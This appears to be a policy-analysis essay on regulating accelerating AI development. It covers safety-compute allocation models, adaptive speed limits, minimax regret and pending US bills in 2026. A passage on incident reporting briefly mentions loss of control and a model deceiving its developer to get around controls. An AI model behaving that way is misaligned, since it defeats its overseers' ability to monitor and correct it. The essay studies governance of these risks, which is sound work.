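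A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough, because a developer that uses every chip for safety never builds the final model. Gan describes a policy that works at 0.69. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed path using only 12.5% of its compute for capability research and the rest for safety. Every model arrives exactly a year later than it would at full speed. Nobody knows whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

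At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed and the fitted productivity. Customers receive no AI services for the first two and a half years, but they lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years because the services are worth so much more in the later years.

A government that could rule out anything below the fitted productivity could adopt a much less strict policy, with 7.5 months of pure safety research and 39% of the compute left for customers afterwards, at a cost of 4.1% over five years. Doubt about what safety research achieves therefore makes the policy stricter here, the opposite of Brainard's result, because the government has promised not to exceed a fixed limit and has to prepare for the case in which its efforts achieve least. When that case becomes bad enough, extra strictness no longer helps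 and the government has to give up one of its promises.

The ceiling also does not keep the total risk of catastrophe low by itself. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.049 a month for all 30 months would give a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than the risk at full speed. The risk is only 8% because this particular policy keeps the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time.

All of these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, so they show what those imply and are not estimates of the real risk. Others think the risk is much lower, and Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk leaves the 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged if the ceiling falls in proportion. The loss of services is more sensitive to the assumptions. If the takeoff period at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the same kind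 of policy removes 43% of five-year services.

### When slowing down raises the risk

If safety research achieves nothing, slower progress only prolongs the time people spend with dangerous models. Gan calculates that, in this case, minimum compute shares set to delay AI by up to a year would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. An age limit on research models, set to cause the same delay, would raise it by 16.8 points, because it slows progress most towards the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

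An early pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research is worthless. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster and finishes only about five months late. The build-up of unused chips therefore lowers the risk here, although many people worry about it. This result assumes that a given advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, the fast catch-up could raise the risk.

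Gan also compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. These differ in, for example, how productive the research is, how much early knowledge carries over to later models, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period.

| Rule | Change in risk in the least favourable version | Change in risk in the most favourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
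| Pause, with freed compute used for safety | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
| Age limit on research models | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |
| Ceiling on risk | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |

Rules that move compute into safety research early lower the risk in all ten versions, but rules that mostly delay the final stages sometimes raise it. So whether we know the sign of the policy effect depends on the restriction, and "slowing AI down" covers too many policies to have a single k. Even for the first two rules, the table is reassuring only if safety research does some good, as it does in all ten versions.

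Unlike the other rules, the ceiling fixes the risk per month and lets the delay vary with safety productivity. At half the fitted productivity, the ceiling in the table delays AI by 25 months, and at a quarter of it, by 52 months. A compute rule fixes when each model arrives, so the risk varies instead. A government that fears a rival more than an accident might therefore prefer a compute rule, even if it knew less about the resulting risk.

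### Choosing a compute rule by minimax regret

Safety productivity determines whether a government can promise both safety and speed, but it hardly affects which compute rule the government should choose. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers a government that must fix the shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers in advance, without knowing which of 13 models of safety research is correct. The delay may not exceed a year, and customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or roughly two months' worth.

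The government uses minimax regret, choosing the rule whose worst-case regret is smallest. Regret is the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the best fixed rule for the version that turns out to be true. In the ten versions where safety research does not make models more capable, the chosen rule's regret is at most 0.15 percentage points, or at most 0.28 points with larger budgets for customers' losses.

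Regret is so low partly because the government knows in advance which rules have acceptable side effects. How long a rule delays AI and how much it takes from customers depend on the compute shares, not on what safety researchers discover. Among the acceptable rules, Gan finds that mostly the same ones do best whether or not safety research is productive. The ranking could change if productivity were lower than in any version tested.

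In the other three versions, safety research also advances capability. For example, a method for understanding a model's mistakes may help its developer train a better model. A rule with a large safety share then delays AI less and harms customers less than expected, and a government that had known this could have justified requiring more safety research. The largest regret rises to 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that becomes available once capability research ends. Finding out in advance whether these spillovers exist would reduce it to zero, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

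A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk. The best fixed rule within this budget lowers the risk only from 75% to 58% in the main scenario. If danger continues after the takeoff period, the chosen rule leaves a 99% risk, but its regret is still small because no other fixed rule within the budget would do much better. Rules that change over time can do better than fixed ones. Starting with more than a third of compute on safety and gradually reducing that share lowers the risk in the main scenario to 51%.

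The extra safety compute can come from serving customers or from capability research, but only taking it from research slows AI down. At this budget, Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source if it uses more than 64% of a developer's compute. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers, so at least 73% went to everything else. That favours slowing research, though the 73% also includes serving free users and Anthropic's own use of its models.

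### Speed limits when developers know more than the government

Gan assumes that developers simply follow the rule. Real developers also learn things about their AI systems that the government doesn't see, and can use that knowledge to decide how far to go. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. In their model, the developer wants to go further than society would like, for example because others bear part of the harm.

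Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guaranteed result across every way the developer might learn, and find that it is a hard limit on how far development may go. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for further research, so it remains free to stop if it finds something alarming. A tax on each unit of research can do far worse. After seeing no disaster, a developer becomes slightly more optimistic, just enough to make continuing worth the tax, although society would want it to stop on the same evidence. They call this "weak optimism" and show that the resulting harm can be unlimited.

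Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), models two ways of learning about a technology. Scaling it up reveals what it does, but nobody can undo the step if the result is bad. Waiting can also bring new information, but it delays the benefits. The best rule in this model is an "adaptive speed limit", which caps the level of the technology at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

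For example, suppose a more powerful generation of AI is worth 1 to society if it is safe and −3 if it is harmful, while its developer gains 1 if it is safe and loses only 1 if it is harmful. Society benefits on average if the chance that the AI is safe exceeds 75%, but the developer wants to go ahead at anything above 50%. A regulator who puts the chance at 80% lets the developer go ahead, which is worth 0.2 to society on average.

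Now suppose the developer runs private tests that have a two-thirds probability of proving the system safe and otherwise lower the chance that it is safe to 40%. The developer goes ahead only if the tests prove the system safe, so the average value to society rises from 0.2 to 0.67. If a bad result could only lower the chance to 60%, the developer would go ahead anyway, and the average would stay at 0.2. Private information never makes society worse off on average, because a developer this eager stops only when society would also want it to stop.

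Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds however the developer might learn, and for a wide range of preferences that make it more willing than society to take risks. The worst case is a developer who knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. So fear of what a company might be hiding is a reason to use a cap instead of a tax, but not to make the cap tighter than the regulator's own evidence justifies.

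The cap changes with that evidence. If the regulator in the example lowered its estimate from 80% to 70%, the next step would be worth −0.2 to society and the cap would block it, whatever the developer believed. A higher estimate would raise the cap again. Nobody can reverse past steps, so a tighter cap can only slow or stop further growth. The regulator has no reason to abandon the rule halfway through, so unlike central banks' commitments, the rule works even if nobody trusts the regulator's promises.

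Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to a world where time also lets people make a harmful technology safe, which brings their model closer to Gan's. They don't say where the limit should be. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems did not cause significant harm and people learned a great deal from them, which a pause would have delayed.

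Their guarantee covers a single developer who can't escape the cap, so it doesn't cover rivals abroad. It also requires a regulator that keeps learning. If companies redact the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report, the regulator may have to keep a cap that is too tight or too loose because it has seen nothing that would justify changing it.

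## Choosing the strength of each government response

A government deciding how strictly to limit AI development is usually both unsure what a restriction will do and afraid of underestimating the problem. This kind of uncertainty weakened the response in Brainard's model, while this kind of fear strengthened it in the robust-control example.

### Both doubts in one formula

The calculation below joins the two earlier models. It is a new illustration, not a published result. The target variable is now

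y = x − (k + ε)r + w

As before, ε is the error in the estimated policy effect, with variance σ², and w is the fictitious opponent's distortion, at a price of θw². The opponent has to choose w without seeing ε. The expected loss minus the opponent's payment is

(x − kr + w)² + σ²r² + λr² − θw²

This is the earlier robust-control problem with σ² + λ in place of λ, so the best response is

r = kx / (k² + (σ² + λ)(θ − 1)/θ)

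A larger σ² lowers r. A lower θ, which means more fear of error, raises it. The result is above the certainty response, kx/(k² + λ), exactly when

σ² < λ/(θ − 1)

When k, x, λ and σ² are 1 and θ is 2, both sides of this condition equal 1. The two effects cancel, so the response is 0.5, the same as under certainty. In the table, k, x and λ stay at 1 while σ² and θ vary.

| Variance of the policy effect (σ²) | No fear of error | θ = 4 | θ = 2 | θ = 1.25 |
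|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

As in the earlier model, fear of error strengthens the response only if acting has a direct cost, which is why λ is on the right-hand side of the condition. Oddly, fear of error therefore strengthens the response in more cases when the policy is more costly.

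The tie at 0.5 depends on the opponent choosing w without seeing ε. If it could see ε first, it would make every miss worse, whether the policy had done too little or too much. The spread in outcomes would then matter more, and the response would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The strength of the response therefore depends on whether the government fears an error in its picture of AI progress that is unrelated to its policy, or one that adds to whatever goes wrong with the policy.

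The formula also leaves out persistence, asymmetric losses, rivals and learning, any of which could matter more than σ² or θ. A stricter response is usually justified if effects persist or if the government fears fast progress more than slow progress. But a restriction can backfire if there are rivals the government can't regulate. The prospect of learning more is a reason to wait only if the government can still repair the damage afterwards.

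### The options in December 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies and President Trump signed in late September 2026. Three stricter proposals are before Congress, but none is law yet. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would run evaluations and could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

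The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The table rates four kinds of measure by their effect on the excess pace of AI progress. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects.

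| Measure | Example | Effect on the pace | Direct cost | What doubt argues for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and outside audits | White House accord | Almost none | Low | More |
| Government review before release | MONITOR Act | Poorly known, possibly small | Moderate | Less, until reviewers have the capacity |
| Limits on capability growth | SAFE AI Act | Direction fairly clear, size unknown | High, but mostly if AI is accelerating | More if the doubt is about acceleration, less if it is about the limit's effects |
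| Pause | Proposed California moratorium | Large at home, unclear abroad | Highest | Less, unless irreversible harm may be close |

### Reporting and audits

A duty to report is useful for the information it provides. It hardly slows anyone down, so its k is close to zero and the formula is little help.

Suppose x is equally likely to be 0 or 2, a unit of strictness is independently equally likely to lower the excess by 0 or 2, and λ is 1. A government that must act before learning either value sets r at 0.33 and has an expected loss of 1.67. Learning x first would lower that loss by 0.33, while learning the policy effect first would lower it by only 0.07. Learning both would lower it by 0.47, more than the two separate gains combined, because knowing what a restriction does is more useful when the government also knows that there is something to restrict.

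Information from reporting and audits is more useful when the government is more uncertain. Ambiguous evidence is therefore a good reason for both, even for someone who thinks it is a poor reason for restrictions.

How much the White House accord will add is uncertain. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the auditor deadline by hiring one on 31 December, before the audit has given the government any new information. If the audit took as long as METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, it would end in mid-March at the earliest.

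An audit of safety controls could also miss the acceleration altogether. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, lists figures that would be more useful. The gap between a company's internal and public models would help a government estimate x. How often people still check the AI's work would be some evidence of how close the research is to running without them, and therefore of ρ. A breakdown of computing power by task would help predict k, the effect of a limit on research computing.

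IFP wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily and advises against requiring it by law. It would reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how models should behave. Voluntary publication would let companies choose which of the most informative numbers to release. Requiring them to report the figures confidentially to the government would avoid much of the resulting bias without revealing the figures to competitors.

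The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations urged senators in a letter to require independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argue that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

Mandatory reporting also has to cover the right events. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the bill defines a critical safety incident as stolen or exposed model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. That definition doesn't cover a sudden doubling of research speed. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to covering it. IFP says the bill would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research.

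### Review before release

AI self-acceleration happens inside companies, which can use a model for research without releasing it. An approval rule that covers only public release, as the MONITOR Act's does, could therefore leave the acceleration unchanged. The rule could even increase it slightly if the developer gives its researchers the chips it had set aside for customers. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also test models before internal use, so their k is probably larger.

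The government already reviews some releases informally. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says that OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The following month, five Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

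Unpredictable strictness raises the expected loss even when the average strictness is right. With k, x, λ and σ² all at 1, the best response without fear of error is 0.33, which lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.67. If the actual strictness varies around 0.33 from case to case with a variance of 0.1, the expected loss rises to 0.97, which removes nearly all the benefit. This assumes that the variation is arbitrary. Variation doesn't cause this harm if reviewers are strict with the more dangerous models and lenient with the rest.

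Reviewers also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a required pre-release review can constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the capacity to review every frontier release. IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

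The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* regards independent verification and review by CAISI as two of the strongest ways to vet models. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier companies to assess, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

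If AI progress speeds up while the number of reviewers stays the same, each AI model gets less scrutiny, so review becomes less effective as the government needs it more. In Brainard's model, this is an unfavourable covariance between the policy's effect and the shock it is meant to offset, and it calls for relying less on review until there is enough review capacity. It is also a reason to build that capacity early.

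If the evidence is too ambiguous for reviewers to decide, a licensing rule like MONITOR's keeps the model unreleased, while a rule that lets the government block a model only after showing serious danger allows its release. Anthropic circulated a draft bill of the second type in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. With a threshold that high, nearly every model whose danger is in doubt would be released. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

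### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing their models. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without people.

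A growth limit caps the outcome, y, and leaves the company to work out how strict its restrictions must be to stay within the limit. This helps a government that can't tell whether AI is accelerating. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0 (no acceleration) or 2 (acceleration), and k and λ are both 1. A fixed restriction of r = 0.5 has an average loss of 1.5. A limit that holds the excess to 1 has no effect if there is no acceleration and requires r = 1 if there is, so its average loss is 1, the same as if the government had known x in advance.

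Uncertainty about how much a restriction achieves makes a growth limit less attractive. Suppose x is 1 for certain, but a unit of strictness removes either 0.5 or 1.5. If each unit removes only 0.5, meeting the limit requires a very strict restriction, which adds heavily to the loss. The best limit then allows an excess of 0.69 and has an expected loss of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for a fixed restriction of 0.44. When both x and the policy effect are uncertain in these ways, the growth limit again has the lower expected loss, 1.38 against 1.56. The limit therefore suits a government that is mainly uncertain about the acceleration.

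But a limit on growth can only work with a measure of growth that everyone accepts. Reasonable analyses of the benchmark data behind METR's assessment put Anthropic's recent progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times its old pace. If the law had set a limit of 1.5, Anthropic's lawyers and the government's could each have picked an analysis that supported their case. A limit on inputs, which the draft also allows, is easier to check, but it brings back the uncertainty about k because nobody knows how much a given cut in computing power would slow progress.

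The draft also has a timing problem, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. If the excess halves every year, about two thirds of it will be gone by then, and the rules may be stricter than necessary. If it grows by a fifth each year, it will be almost a third larger.

### Do limits on AI research work best when AI drives the speed-up?

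Brainard's covariance exception allows a government to use a policy with uncertain effects more strongly if the policy works best when the problem is worst. Limits on the use of AI in research seem like good candidates because they act on the suspected cause of the acceleration.

Suppose the excess is 1, λ is 1, and a complete ban (r = 1) would remove whatever part of the excess is due to AI. METR's rough guess is that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, which would put AI's part at 0.8 and leave 0.2 from everything else. If these figures were certain, the best response would be r = 0.49.

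Now suppose AI contributes either 0.6 or 1.0, with even odds. If the government is sure that the total excess is 1 and is unsure only how much of it AI causes, the response drops slightly, to 0.48, because the ban is weaker when AI contributes less but the problem is no smaller. If the government is sure instead that other causes contribute 0.2, a larger contribution from AI means a larger total, and the response rises to 0.50. These differences hardly matter, but if the uncertainty is much wider, with AI contributing either 0 or 1.6 on top of the same 0.2, the response rises to 0.63.

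So the exception holds if the government is unsure how much AI is adding to the pace, but not if the only dispute is over how to divide a known speed-up between AI and new hires.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month age limit on research models becomes stricter as AI progress speeds up, as it should. At the old pace, the limit keeps those models nine months of progress behind the newest ones, but if the pace doubles, the gap grows to what would previously have been eighteen months of progress.

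Evasion works in the opposite direction. The more AI speeds up research, the more a company gains by breaking the rule or relabeling its research. For example, suppose x is either 2 or 0, and a unit of strictness removes 1.5 in one case and 0.5 in the other. With λ at 1, the best response is 0.67 if the rule works better when x is 2, and 0.22 if it works worse then. If the rule's effect did not depend on the size of the problem, the best response would be 0.44.

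The exception seems plausible for an age limit that auditors can enforce, but doubtful for a rule that relies on companies' own descriptions of their work. Even for an enforceable age limit, the exception applies only to the pace, because an age limit raised the risk of catastrophe under some of Gan's assumptions.

### A pause

On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A federal bill would go much further by permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

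In the main example, a complete stop is never optimal under the formula. If progress is twice as fast as safeguards can handle, halting it takes r = 2 and leaves y at −1, so the loss is 5, compared with 1 for doing nothing. The case for a pause has to rest on something the formula omits, such as a point of no return or the extra safety research in Gan's early pause.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and safe development is possible. He heads a leading AI company, so he has an obvious interest in the answer. Still, he is right to raise the question of foreign rivals, whose response is the main uncertainty. If inspectors can enforce a pause at home, its effect on domestic progress is clearer than that of any other measure, but domestic law cannot determine what happens abroad. If foreign rivals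 could make the world less safe during a pause, uncertainty about what they would do is a reason to pause less. But it is also uncertain how close the point of no return is, and that is a reason to pause more.

A temporary moratorium at least lets the government change its mind when better evidence arrives, while a permanent ban does so only if a later Congress is willing to repeal it. The SAFE AI Act contains a much narrower pause, aimed at individual models. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That standard avoids most of the downsides of a general pause, but it could be hard to meet when the danger is a gradual acceleration that no single model causes.

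### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of automated AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling that pace, but they did not ask it to start slowing development.

IFP breaks the argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow it is a good way to deal with those risks. In the model's terms, the claims are that x will be large or persistent, that a large excess is dangerous, and that somebody can build an instrument with a dependable k. IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but thinks the other two claims rest more on qualitative arguments. It also notes that the letter gives no specific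 justification for any of the three claims.

The signers have presumably seen evidence that outsiders haven't, so their alarm is some evidence about x. It is weak evidence about k, because people don't learn from working at an AI company how well an international agreement would hold.

People who support "pacing" may also mean different things by it. The AI Futures Project defines it as moderating when a jurisdiction develops AI above a given level of capability, and its own proposals include a pause. Under IFP's conditional version, the government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move people and computing power into safety research, protection against misuse, or wider use of existing AI. IFP says that capabilities might still improve much faster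 than they do today.

A conditional rule of this kind does little harm if the acceleration turns out to be small, which is also the main advantage of a growth limit. It also commits the government in advance. But a government that announces a threshold and then fails to act when a company crosses it will find the next threshold harder to enforce.

### When "low-regret" means low cost

IFP then proposes 23 preparatory measures. Each should target serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have low costs or clear benefits even if the risks prove unlikely. They should not penalise cautious companies and countries or create a regulatory apparatus that others are likely to misuse.

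People often call measures like these "low-regret", which differs from minimax regret. IFP's cost criterion covers how much a government would regret a measure if the danger never came. Minimax regret also covers how much it would regret having done too little if the danger did come.

The earlier example shows the difference. With x at 0 or 2 and k and λ at 1, a restriction of 0.1 has a regret of 0.02 if there is no problem and 1.62 if there is one. This restriction imposes little burden, but its largest regret is more than three times the 0.5 of the minimax-regret choice.

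Preparation can still have low regret in the full sense if it lets the government act well later. Suppose that building the capacity to learn x before choosing a restriction adds 0.1 to the loss. The regret is then 0.1 whichever value is true, well below 0.5. But this assumes that waiting does no harm. If waiting adds more than 0.4 to the loss when x is 2, the largest regret of preparing and waiting is above 0.5, and the government would do better to restrict AI at once. Whether a preparatory list is enough therefore depends on how quickly damage accumulates and whether it is reversible.

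Some items on the list could also have high regret in the dangerous case. IFP recommends ensuring that the United States has enough electricity and can build data centres, partly to preserve its lead over China and so gain time to manage the risks. This helps if the United States uses that time for caution, but it raises x if American companies use the extra computing power to accelerate their own research. Funding for biosecurity, or for technology to verify international agreements, does not have this drawback.

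### Spending heavily while regulating lightly

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want governments to prepare, and would have them spend far more on it. They recommend avoiding overregulation in the short term while building institutions that could regulate competently later. The "radical" part is that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on this.

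They start from four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that AI capable of changing society as much as the industrial revolution did will arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows in detail what such systems will do or how best to govern them. Third, a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some oversight. Fourth, the necessary institutions take years to build, so a government has to start building them before the technology arrives.

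Winter and Bullock argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted can still be worth paying for, given what is at stake. Their argument rests on expected value, with a very large loss in one outcome, rather than on planning for the worst case. Someone could cite the same stakes to defend strict limits on AI, but Winter and Bullock resist that step because they consider the money spent negligible and the loss of innovation serious. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the long-run risk, since authoritarian states would keep developing AI, and they think powerful AI might prevent catastrophes such as pandemics.

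Their case against acting early resembles Brainard's. Governments have a poor record of predicting technology, so early rules are likely to work badly, and regulators find it hard to change an approach once they have committed to it. Their example is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. This supports light regulation now, provided governments recognise when to do more and still have time to do it.

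That condition is becoming harder to meet. If building institutions takes years and AI progress has already doubled in speed, a government could need strict rules before anyone is able to administer them. Winter and Bullock accept that a substantive response may become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers appear. But the evidence so far is ambiguous, and people disagree about whether that moment has come. A government that follows their advice should therefore decide in advance what evidence would justify such a response.

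Wanting to keep options open can also be a reason to oppose a regulatory bill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the Great American AI Act, a draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act, the best federal framework proposed up to then. Bullock still judged it harmful on balance as written, because it would have broadly overridden state AI laws. The three bills now before Congress would not override state laws so broadly.

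### Howell's case against treating uncertainty as risk

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, questions whether regulators can manage this kind of danger in advance. Howell argues that generative AI keeps changing and interacts with complicated human systems, so its outcomes are uncertain in Knight's sense, and rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and proposes rules for specific uses, compensation for people who are harmed, and insurance.

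A government can use minimax to choose a policy without knowing the probabilities, and minimax can lead to more action as well as less, so missing probabilities alone don't justify holding back. Howell's conclusion also requires the harms to be small enough to compensate and local enough to learn from. That is a reasonable assumption for a faulty hiring tool or a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. Insurance helps much less if an accident is too large for any insurer to cover or leaves nobody to compensate.

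Howell was writing about AI applications in use, two years before the evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Rules for specific uses apply to a model only once someone deploys it, for example in a hospital or a bank. A company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one has no customers who could be harmed by it and bring claims, so these remedies would not affect the acceleration until its results reached the public.
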